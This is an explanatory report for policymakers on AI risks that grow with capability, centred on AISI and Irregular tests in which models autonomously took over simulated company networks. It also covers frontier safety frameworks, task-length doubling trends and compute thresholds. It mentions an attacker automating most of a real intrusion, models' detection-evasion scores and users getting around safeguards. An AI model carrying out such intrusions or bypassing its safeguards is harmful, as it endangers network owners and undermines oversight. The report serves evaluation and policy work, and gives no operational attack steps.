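# Explaining AI risks that grow with capability to policymakers

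## What a capability-dependent risk is, and who has to be told about it

A capability-dependent risk is a risk whose size depends mainly on what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. It can be small with one year's systems and large with the next year's, even if nobody's intentions change and no more people use the technology. Governments have mostly discussed three examples: an AI system that helps an untrained person build a biological or chemical weapon, one that carries out a serious attack on a computer network, and one that operates outside anyone's control. All three concern general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task and gain abilities with each new version, such as chat assistants and the agents built on them.

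Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argued to an audience of governments that the general pace of improvement in AI was predictable, but that it was very hard to predict when a system would acquire a particular skill, including a dangerous one (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). To convey how unusual this is, he asked them to imagine that every new model of car had some chance of gaining a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost.

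Much of the harm that people do with AI today is different in that policymakers can start from cases that have already happened and count them. Criminals clone a relative's voice to ask for money, or make fake intimate images of a colleague or classmate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2 per cent of respondents said that someone had generated fake intimate images of them. The statistics are patchy, partly because embarrassed victims don't report, but a minister can meet people who have been harmed. Better models do make these harms worse. In one study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time.

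Other harms grow only in proportion to use. Suppose that a chat assistant gives unsafe medical advice in one conversation out of 10,000. Doubling the number of conversations will roughly double the number of people who get unsafe advice, and a health ministry that knows the error rate and the number of users can project the total. A capability-dependent risk cannot be projected this way, because it depends on whether the model can complete a dangerous task at all. Adding users doesn't give a model that ability, but once it has it, a handful of users may be enough to cause the harm.

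Bengio and colleagues use "emerging risks" to mean risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Their term is broader than "capability-dependent risk" because it includes fraud and deepfakes.

### Part of an attack, and the whole of it

An attack on a company's network happens in stages. The attackers choose a target and study it, find a weakness in its software, write code to exploit it, get in, keep their access, and then steal data or destroy systems.

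One AI model might help with only parts of a cyberattack. It can search a program for weaknesses, write malicious code and disguise that code from antivirus software, but a person has to choose the target, divide the operation into pieces the model can handle, and step in when something goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues found that this kind of collaboration was still the dominant pattern in late 2025, when models issued irrelevant commands, lost track of their progress, and failed to recover from simple errors. A second, more capable model would complete the whole attack unaided once somebody gave it a target.

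The difference matters because skilled people are scarce. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the effort in an intrusion, with people involved only at critical decisions. If skilled labour is what limits attackers, then doing a tenth to a fifth of the old work lets them attempt five to ten times as many intrusions. Remove the last tenth and the supply of skilled attackers stops being a limit at all. What remains is the cost of running the model, and whatever the defenders do. (Defenders want these abilities too, since they have to find a weakness before they can repair it.)

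Bengio and colleagues knew of no fully autonomous attack in the real world, but their evidence stops before December 2025. The incidents of 2026 have made that finding out of date, so repeating it in a briefing now will mislead readers.

### The vocabulary, and where it came from

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the label keeps moving to newer systems.

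*Uplift* is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to carry out a task, compared with other tools. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this way of thinking in 2023, describes the ideal measurement in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Testers would recruit determined people with no relevant expertise and ask them to produce a particular weapon. Everyone would have textbooks and search engines, but only half would have the model, and the testers would compare how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment because it would produce weapons, so testers use harmless stand-ins for the hardest steps or, more often, question sets that are much easier than the real task. A model that fails the easier test probably can't do the real task, but a pass is much weaker evidence that it can.

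A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a government judges that a model needs stronger safeguards. Under an *if-then commitment*, if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place. In the network example, the commitment might be that if a model can complete an attack unaided, its developer must check who uses its hacking skills and guard its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) well enough to stop criminals from copying them. In Karnofsky's version, a developer that cannot yet do these things must wait until it can. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards.

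According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the concept of these frameworks in 2023. Anthropic was the first major developer to adopt it, with a Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) aimed the policy at catastrophes that an AI model directly causes and that would be impossible without it, with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

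The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic based loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Models at the time were at level 2. They might give some instructions for a bioweapon, but these were too unreliable to be useful or included nothing that a search engine couldn't supply. A model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic put off defining level 4 because it was too far from existing systems. It also committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, a promise that it loosened in 2026.

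Six weeks later the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Amodei presented the policy as a prototype for regulation and said it was not a substitute. The summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the policy's announcement.

In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to do the same. The UK government announced that each would publish a framework stating when a severe risk would become intolerable, and that in the most extreme case they would not develop or deploy a model. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records a softer promise by 27 nations to develop shared risk thresholds. By METR's count, four more companies later joined the original 16, and twelve had published a framework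 by March 2025. A late-2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, showed six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

### Who has to be told

Companies made nearly all of these promises voluntarily. The people who decide whether to make them mandatory have quite different powers and timetables.

Legislators can pass laws, hold hearings, demand documents and approve spending. A law is their strongest tool but also their slowest. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, while a hearing takes weeks to arrange. A legislator's staff do much of the reading, draft the questions and amendments, and often decide whether the subject reaches the legislator at all, so the first briefing usually goes to them.

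Ministers can act faster if they stay within existing law and budgets. They can order a review, fund a testing body or sign an international statement, sometimes within weeks. The 27 nations reached their agreement at Seoul half a year after the Bletchley summit. But a minister who wants to impose new legal duties on a developer usually has to go through the legislature, on its timetable.

Civil servants seldom make the final choice, but they write the options that a minister chooses from. They also run consultations, draft guidance and write the terms on which government buys software, work that takes weeks or months. They often stay in their jobs longer than the minister, so they are a good audience for anything a government will have to remember until a future model crosses a threshold.

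Regulators use powers that the law has already given them. A regulator of banks or electricity networks could ask firms this month how they would cope with ten times as many competent intrusions. It probably could not order an AI developer to do anything. Even within its remit, a new rule commonly requires a consultation and takes a year or more. These times are rough and vary a good deal between countries.

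Whatever their post, they are likely to want answers to the same questions: is it real, how soon, and what should I do?

For the network example, the answer to "is it real" should set out the chain of stages and say plainly which ones AI systems have carried out, who was using the systems, and who reported it. "How soon" can't honestly be answered with a date. Karnofsky's argument for if-then commitments is useful here, because people can agree on such a commitment without agreeing on timing. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year can expect safeguards next year, while someone who thinks it will never arrive is agreeing to little more than the cost of running tests.

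What a policymaker should do depends on their role. A legislator might require developers to disclose the results of their attack tests, and an official might write such tests into a purchasing contract. Bengio and colleagues deliberately make no policy recommendations in their review, so a briefer who relies on it has to find the options elsewhere and should say whose options they are.

### Why the message is hard to get across

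The worst harm from a capability-dependent risk has not happened yet, and if the safeguards work it never will, so a politician who acts in time cannot point to the people they saved. Anthropic describes its own policy as an attempt to deal with risks that were not present when it wrote the document. Evidence for such risks comes largely from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory, which persuade a committee less readily than a constituent who has lost her savings. The network example is easier to explain in one respect, because criminals and state-linked groups already use AI for parts of their attacks. But that familiarity can also lead a listener to treat the whole subject as ordinary cybercrime, for which a government already has an agency, and to miss what changes when attackers no longer need skilled people.

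Developers hold most of the technical evidence. They know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did in internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for good reasons such as security. They also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Outsiders cannot simply build their own model to check, because a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues add that there are no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their frameworks. Even the figure of 80 to 90 per cent for the intrusion reported in November 2025 came from the developer whose models the attacker had used.

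Timing is also a problem. Amodei told the governments at Bletchley that the threats were "relatively limited" with the systems of that day but likely to become very serious "at some unknown point in the near future". A warning without a date is hard to plan for, but it is also hard to dismiss. Anthropic wrote its level 3 in September 2023 for models that did not yet exist, and switched on the matching safeguards 20 months later, in May 2025. The EU's AI Act took twice as long to get from proposal to entry into force. Policymakers therefore have to choose between acting early on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".

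Legislators also have reason to consider the interests of those who advise them. A company that tests its own models has a reason to find them safe. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged "a temptation to make the tests too easy". Sceptics also suspect that developers have a motive to overstate the danger, since a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. A developer that offers its own policy as a prototype for regulation may also hope for rules that it already meets. These suspicions don't show that a given warning is false, but a legislator can reasonably hold them. Outside experts have interests too. METR sells no model, but it proposed these frameworks and now catalogues them, so it has a stake in the idea. Government testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute,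 can advise ministers without having anything to sell, though they too depend on developers for early access to the models they test.

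## Showing how a small risk can grow quickly

A simple calculation can show why a risk that depends on capability can rise sharply while the technology improves at a steady pace, and a legislator who doubts an adviser's motives can still check the calculation. A model may get slightly more reliable at each stage of an attack and so go from almost never finishing to usually finishing. The length of task it can handle may double at regular intervals, so that a job that looked years away comes within reach in months. Or each new version may take less skill to direct, which greatly increases the number of people who can do so.

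### A chain of 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full takeover takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Suppose a model has the same probability, p, of succeeding at each step, no step affects any other, and one failure ends the attack. The chance of completing the whole attack is then p^32, or 32 copies of p multiplied together.

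| Success at each step | Success at all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

When the model's success rate on each step rises from 90 to 95 per cent, it completes nearly six times as many attacks, though someone who watches it attempt a single step will hardly notice the improvement. The earlier rise from 80 to 90 per cent was twice as large, but anyone who counted only completed attacks would have missed it.

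AISI's cyber tests roughly show this kind of growth. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps on a simulated network, which testers call a range, and never finished. Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With only ten attempts each, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 7 to 65 per cent for the earlier version and 26 to 88 per cent for the later one, so the later version may not really be twice as good. However, it also completed a second range that the earlier version had never finished.

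The formula is too simple for forecasting. If all 32 steps were equally hard and each run ended at its first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about one run in five, and a model that averaged 22 would finish nearly half. Both models finished a smaller share than that. The samples are small, but this is what one would expect if a few steps are much harder than the rest. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports something similar for software. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

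Steps also affect one another. A wrong assumption early on can spoil every later step. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, describes models that do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix their own mistakes. Dependence between steps can also help the attacker, since one administrator's password may give access to several systems. A model that fails at a step can often try again or find a way around it.

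An attacker can also repeat the whole attack. AISI put the cost of one long run with Opus 4.6 at about $85. At a 3 per cent success rate, an attacker would need about 29 runs on average, which would cost roughly $2,500. Serious harm could therefore begin well before most attacks succeed, if nobody notices the failures.

The Last Ones range has no active defenders or defensive tools, so nobody could have noticed an attack, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, and the designers put the weaknesses there on purpose. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

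### The harder test of December 2026

AISI has since built a range that is closer to a well-run company's network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. The controls included signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that monitors each computer for signs of attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI told the models only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

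OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that went to completion, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none, as Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reported. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. (The "just over five hours" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) was the fastest run.)

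Anyone who briefs on this result should also give its limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords. No human or AI team was responding to the intrusion. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant them to have to break into. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, warns against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or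 a larger budget could improve the scores.

A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra always solved Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, although their scores on Irregular's single tasks in network attack were only six points apart, at 100 and 94 per cent. The two tests differ in many ways, so this comparison is loose. The models were almost level on evading detection, at 52 and 51 per cent.

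### What "sudden" means

Researchers have argued about jumps like this before. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collects dozens of examples. On simple arithmetic, for instance, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, but scores climbed steeply once the model passed a certain size. A developer extrapolating from the small models would have predicted continued failure.

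In a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the jumps came largely from how researchers had scored the answers. A model gets a five-digit sum right only if it gets every digit right, so steady improvement on each digit looks like a sudden jump in correct sums, just as p^32 rises sharply when p nears 1. When they gave the GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the jump disappeared. They also found that over 92 per cent of the apparent emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, one of which accepted only exact matches.

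Both papers are about models that are now several generations old, and they mostly compare models by size. But their dispute still matters to anyone who uses the word "sudden". Partial credit is the better measure for a scientist tracking how a skill develops. A hospital cares whether an intruder reaches its records, so the all-or-nothing score is much closer to what it needs to know. A briefer can fairly say that completed attacks rose suddenly, but should add that the underlying skills may have been improving gradually. Testers who record partial progress have a chance of anticipating the rise, as they could when the average on The Last Ones went from 16 steps to 22.

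Tracking partial progress closely does not guarantee an accurate forecast. AISI tracks it as closely as anyone, but it predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra did, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

### Regular doubling, and where the line starts

Under the chain formula, halving the failure rate at each step doubles the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing in a row. At 90 per cent reliability per step, that number is about 7, and at 95 per cent it is about 14. This may partly explain why the length of tasks that models can complete has doubled repeatedly.

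METR measures the length of task a model can complete as a *time horizon*. It times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs a model on the same tasks several times, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people took. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, which the model usually finishes sooner.

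AISI also measures time horizons for cyber tasks, but at 80 per cent success. It put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at 16 minutes. Five doublings would raise that to about eight and a half hours, still less than half the time an expert needs for The Last Ones, and a sixth would raise it to 17 hours. An attack can therefore seem safely out of reach for most of the time that models are approaching it.

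The time six doublings take depends on the rate, and estimates of the rate vary widely. The METR figures below are from METR (2026), which updated its task set in January.

| Measured by | Period | Doubling time | Range | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 50% success | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 162 to 223 | 3.6 times |
| METR, 50% success | since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 | 7 times |
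| METR, 50% success | since 2024 | 89 days | none given | 17 times |
| AISI, cyber, 80% success | estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | none given | 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber, 80% success | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 4.1 to 5.0 | 6 times |

METR's ranges are confidence intervals. AISI's range shows only how much the estimate changes when any one model is left out, so it understates the uncertainty.

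The three METR rows describe the same technology, but the growth rate depends on where the line starts. Without lying, a briefer could alarm a committee by starting in 2024 and reporting seventeenfold growth a year, or calm it by starting in 2019 and reporting less than fourfold. A line with a recent start captures the change that came in late 2024 with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but it is based on few models. A longer period gives a steadier line but averages over years when developers built models differently. The choice of tasks also affects the growth rate. With METR's older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, not 89. The January figures are also not exact, because METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026.

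Other work shows the same sensitivity to the starting date. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a Lyptus Research study that put the doubling time for offensive cyber tasks at 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned, however, that growth in the comparison years might have been unusually slow.

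A briefer with room for only one figure could say that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every four to five months since late 2024. This range covers AISI's estimates of 4.7 months for cyber tasks and 4.2 months for software tasks, which AISI calculated from METR's data. The briefer should add that growth was slower when measured over longer periods.

The trend is becoming harder to measure because the tests are too easy for recent models. Only six of AISI's cyber tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. METR said in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Growth on tasks that a computer can mark was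 still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker on work that called for judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI systems and judged none of the results useful.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that charts of this kind mislead because benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports his claim that the horizons are shorter. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. METR had estimated that a model released in February had an even chance of completing tasks that would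 take a person 12 hours.

The same data give less support to Naam's argument about growth. In March the agents completed only 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they did better than that on tasks twice as long, which suggests that the length of task they could handle at least doubled in seven months, if the mix of tasks stayed similar. Naam bases his case on the 80 per cent success level, where he finds much slower growth.

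For the network example, I would take Naam's warning about the level seriously, but his warning about the trend less so. The outcome of an intrusion is easy to check because the attacker either has the administrator's password or doesn't. That makes intrusion more like the tasks on which METR still finds exponential growth, though a live security team would make the work messier.

### When the work needs less skill

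AISI sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to do them: one to three years for "apprentice" tasks, three to ten for "practitioner" tasks and more than ten for "expert" tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 experts, 10,000 practitioners and 100,000 apprentices, and that one person in 1,000 at every level would carry out a whole intrusion for money if they were able to. If only experts are able to, the country has one attacker. If a new model lowers the required experience by one level, so that practitioners can do it too, the country has 11. If the next model lowers it by one more level, to apprentices, the country has 111.

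Nobody knows the real numbers, and an attacker needs more than the ability to do harm. An extortionist still has to collect the ransom without getting caught. People with little skill may also be less willing or less organised than the example assumes.

British officials also expect AI to enable more attackers. In its assessment of the threat to 2027, NCSC considered it "highly likely" that the spread of AI tools would give more states and groups the ability to break into networks. British intelligence assessments use that phrase for odds of roughly 80 to 90 per cent. James Babbage of the National Crime Agency, quoted by the law firm Slaughter and May, expected AI to increase the number of cyber criminals by lowering the barriers to entry. These are expert opinions, not measurements, and the Zero Energy test can't be used to check them because AISI did not measure how much the models would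 help a human attacker.

How soon less skilled people get such a model depends partly on open-weight releases, which anyone can download and run. Users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the model once it is released. In July 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. They were also cheaper. A long attack run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

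A briefer should avoid multiplying these effects together, because they largely reflect the same progress. Better reliability at each step is one reason models can handle longer tasks, and a model that handles longer tasks needs less help from a skilled person.

### Why people expect too little growth

Most people misjudge repeated multiplication, even when they have good figures. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a few years of a rising pollution index, as numbers or as a graph, and asked for an intuitive estimate of its value some years later. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give an answer below 10 per cent of the correct one.

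To illustrate that error, suppose an index reads 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. At the same growth rate, it will reach about 22,000 five years later, so an estimate below 10 per cent of the correct value would be below 2,200. People's estimates were worse when the series grew faster. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved them.

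Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast had more success in *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (2020). They ran three studies in the United States in late March that year, while the virus was spreading fast. In the first, participants described the growth in cases as if it were roughly linear, conservatives more so than liberals. In the other two, the researchers instructed some participants to avoid this mistake. These participants perceived faster growth than those who weren't given the instruction and, as a result, supported social distancing more.

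Epidemics are an imperfect comparison for AI. An epidemic grows exponentially because each infected person infects others, and in 2020 officials published new counts every day. The doubling of AI time horizons is a pattern in a few dozen test results, with no comparable law behind it. If the trend slows, an audience that has learned to expect doubling will overestimate growth instead of underestimating it. It is therefore safer to do the multiplication for the audience, using two doubling rates. Starting from a 16-minute horizon, two years of growth gives about two hours if the horizon doubles every eight months, and about nine hours if it doubles every 4.7 months.

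### Drawing an honest chart

The vertical axis needs a full description, including the success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies METR's data as they stood in October 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50 per cent success and 70 minutes for 80 per cent. A chart labelled "length of task AI can do" could show either. On an ordinary scale, steady doubling looks flat for years and then nearly vertical towards the end of the chart, whatever the end date. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal division multiplies the value by the same amount, it looks like a straight line, which an audience may mistake for slow growth. A logarithmic scale is better for spotting a change in the trend, as long as the axis has plain labels such as "15 minutes", "1 hour" and "8 hours" and the speaker explains them.

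Every point on the chart should show its uncertainty interval. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and people can dispute a single model's score for other reasons too. If a model has solved nearly everything in a test, the chart should show its score as a minimum. If the chart has a trend line, a second line from a different starting year will show how much the trend depends on the starting year.

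The chart itself should show each model's release date, its test date, and the date of the figure's last update. METR warns that its tracker is not a complete record of the most capable models, so a gap at the right-hand edge may only mean that nobody has published a measurement. For the network example, a small table with a caption may work better than a curve. The caption could read: "Attempts in which a model finished a 32-step simulated attack unaided: Claude Opus 4.6, 0 of 10; Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 (April 2026); a later version, 6 of 10 (May 2026). The network had no defenders, and the attacker started inside."

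The briefer should also say in advance what would count as a slowdown. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a record that had not doubled after nine or ten months would be good evidence of one, provided the test still had tasks hard enough to show improvement. In the network example, the relevant test is a range with a live security team. If several new generations of models failed to get past it, or if their scores for evading detection stayed near the 52 per cent that Irregular measured for GPT-6 Astra, a committee would have reason to think the danger to well-defended networks was growing more slowly than the headline tests suggest. As of early December 2026, AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow.

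## Choosing what the threshold measures

Whether or not growth slows, a government has to decide in advance when it will impose more requirements on a developer. It can base this threshold on the amount of computation used to train a model, the developer's size, what the model can do in a test, an estimate of the harm it might cause, or an ability that the government wants nobody to build. A regulator can check the amount of computation fairly easily, but it is only loosely related to harm. A minister would rather use an estimate of the harm, but nobody can yet produce a reliable one.

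### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. One Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so 10^25 operations would take a thousand of them about a year.

Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. American rules have used a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 operations. It appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor rescinded in January 2025, and in California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025.

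*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of such figures. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its data, whereas ability can't be tested until the model exists. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing how the model works. A developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold, without improving its methods, ends up with a weaker model.

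Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, because each link between compute and risk is imperfect. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting its data, better prediction usually makes it more capable, and greater capability usually brings more risk. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold would have to tell the regulator and test the model, and the safeguards required would depend on the test results. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a full risk assessment.

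Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that compute thresholds will catch the right models. (She headed the research lab of Cohere, an AI developer, so she had a professional stake in where regulators set the threshold.) On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores by models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) rose from an average of about 39 per cent to about 77 per cent in two years. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, with 180 billion. Hooker attributes much of this progress to better data and training methods. But she is comparing models by number of parameters, and a small model can still use a lot of compute if it is trained on a lot of data. Her examples are therefore stronger evidence against judging models by size than against judging them by compute.

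Her other objections are harder to answer. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Biden's order also had a lower limit, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One model exceeded that limit sixfold without seeming more dangerous than earlier ones, and a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the total. The rules also did not specify whether to add up the compute of models combined in one product if each was below the limit. Finally, two models can have the same compute even if only one has had safety training.

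These are strong objections to compute as a measure of danger, but Heim and Koessler were defending it as a first filter. They count against a first filter only if dangerous models fall below the threshold, which has become more likely since 2024. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below the threshold may match those above it if the user pays for more compute when running it. This has limits, since a model of GPT-4's generation might not make good use of 100,000 times more compute. Still, a count of training compute excludes spending on running the model, such as the $168 cost of a median run in AISI's hardest network test. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists among the ways to get comparable ability with much less compute.

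Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, because later training typically added about 1 per cent. Reasoning models get much of their ability from that later training and from computing at the time of use, so this part of their proposal is now the most out of date. The preamble to the EU's Act also counts later training, but not computing after release.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. When Hooker wrote, only a handful exceeded 10^25 operations and no deployed model exceeded 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A regulator could process notifications about models well behind the frontier but receive none about a smaller, more dangerous model.

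Hooker proposes a threshold that moves automatically to cover a fixed top share of each year's models, judged on an index of several measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also recommends thresholds that move. Covering a fixed share would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but it would include models in a year when none was dangerous and miss some dangerous ones in a year when many were. It seems better to keep a compute threshold for deciding who must notify the regulator, revise it regularly, and let the regulator include a model below it if test results justify that.

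### The developer's size or spending

A government can instead base the threshold on the company's size. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have crossed the compute threshold and also have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms rather than AI models, applies its strictest duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Auditors and tax authorities can check revenue and have long experience catching companies that misstate it.

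Spending on training is closely related to compute. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and for one of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. The amount of computing a dollar buys had been doubling roughly every two years. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers smaller companies over time, while a fixed spending threshold exempts ever larger training runs.

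Although a developer's size is a reasonable guide to whether it can afford a testing team, it is a poor guide to whether it has built something dangerous. A government laboratory may have no revenue, and a small firm can adapt a powerful open-weight model for a tiny fraction of its original training cost. The number of users is even less useful in the network example, because a few attackers would be enough.

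### Tested ability

A capability threshold depends on what the model can do. Anthropic's original level 3 was a capability threshold without a number, but simulated networks make a numerical one possible. A government could require stronger safeguards for any model that finishes AISI's 32-step attack in at least half of its attempts. The developer could run the test itself or give AISI or a firm like Irregular access to run it.

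In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, advise governments to set thresholds well before the point of disaster. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety while data are scarce. They recommend acting when a model adds "substantial" risk, before the risk becomes "severe". For an open-weight model, which a developer can't withdraw once it is released, they suggest a threshold perhaps halfway to the level of a human expert. They would also set some thresholds as if the model had no safeguards, because in early 2025 users could get around virtually all safeguards.

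A threshold also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. Raman and colleagues describe two. One requires the average result to stay below the limit, and the stricter one requires the upper end of its confidence interval to stay below it. If the limit had been half of all attempts, the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested would have met the first rule but not the second. It completed 3 of 10 attempts, but the interval ran up to 65 per cent. Under the stricter rule, Anthropic would have had to run more attempts or add safeguards.

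Raman and colleagues want a small improvement to lead to more testing rather than count as a breach. If every detectable improvement counted as a breach, developers would have a reason to measure less carefully.

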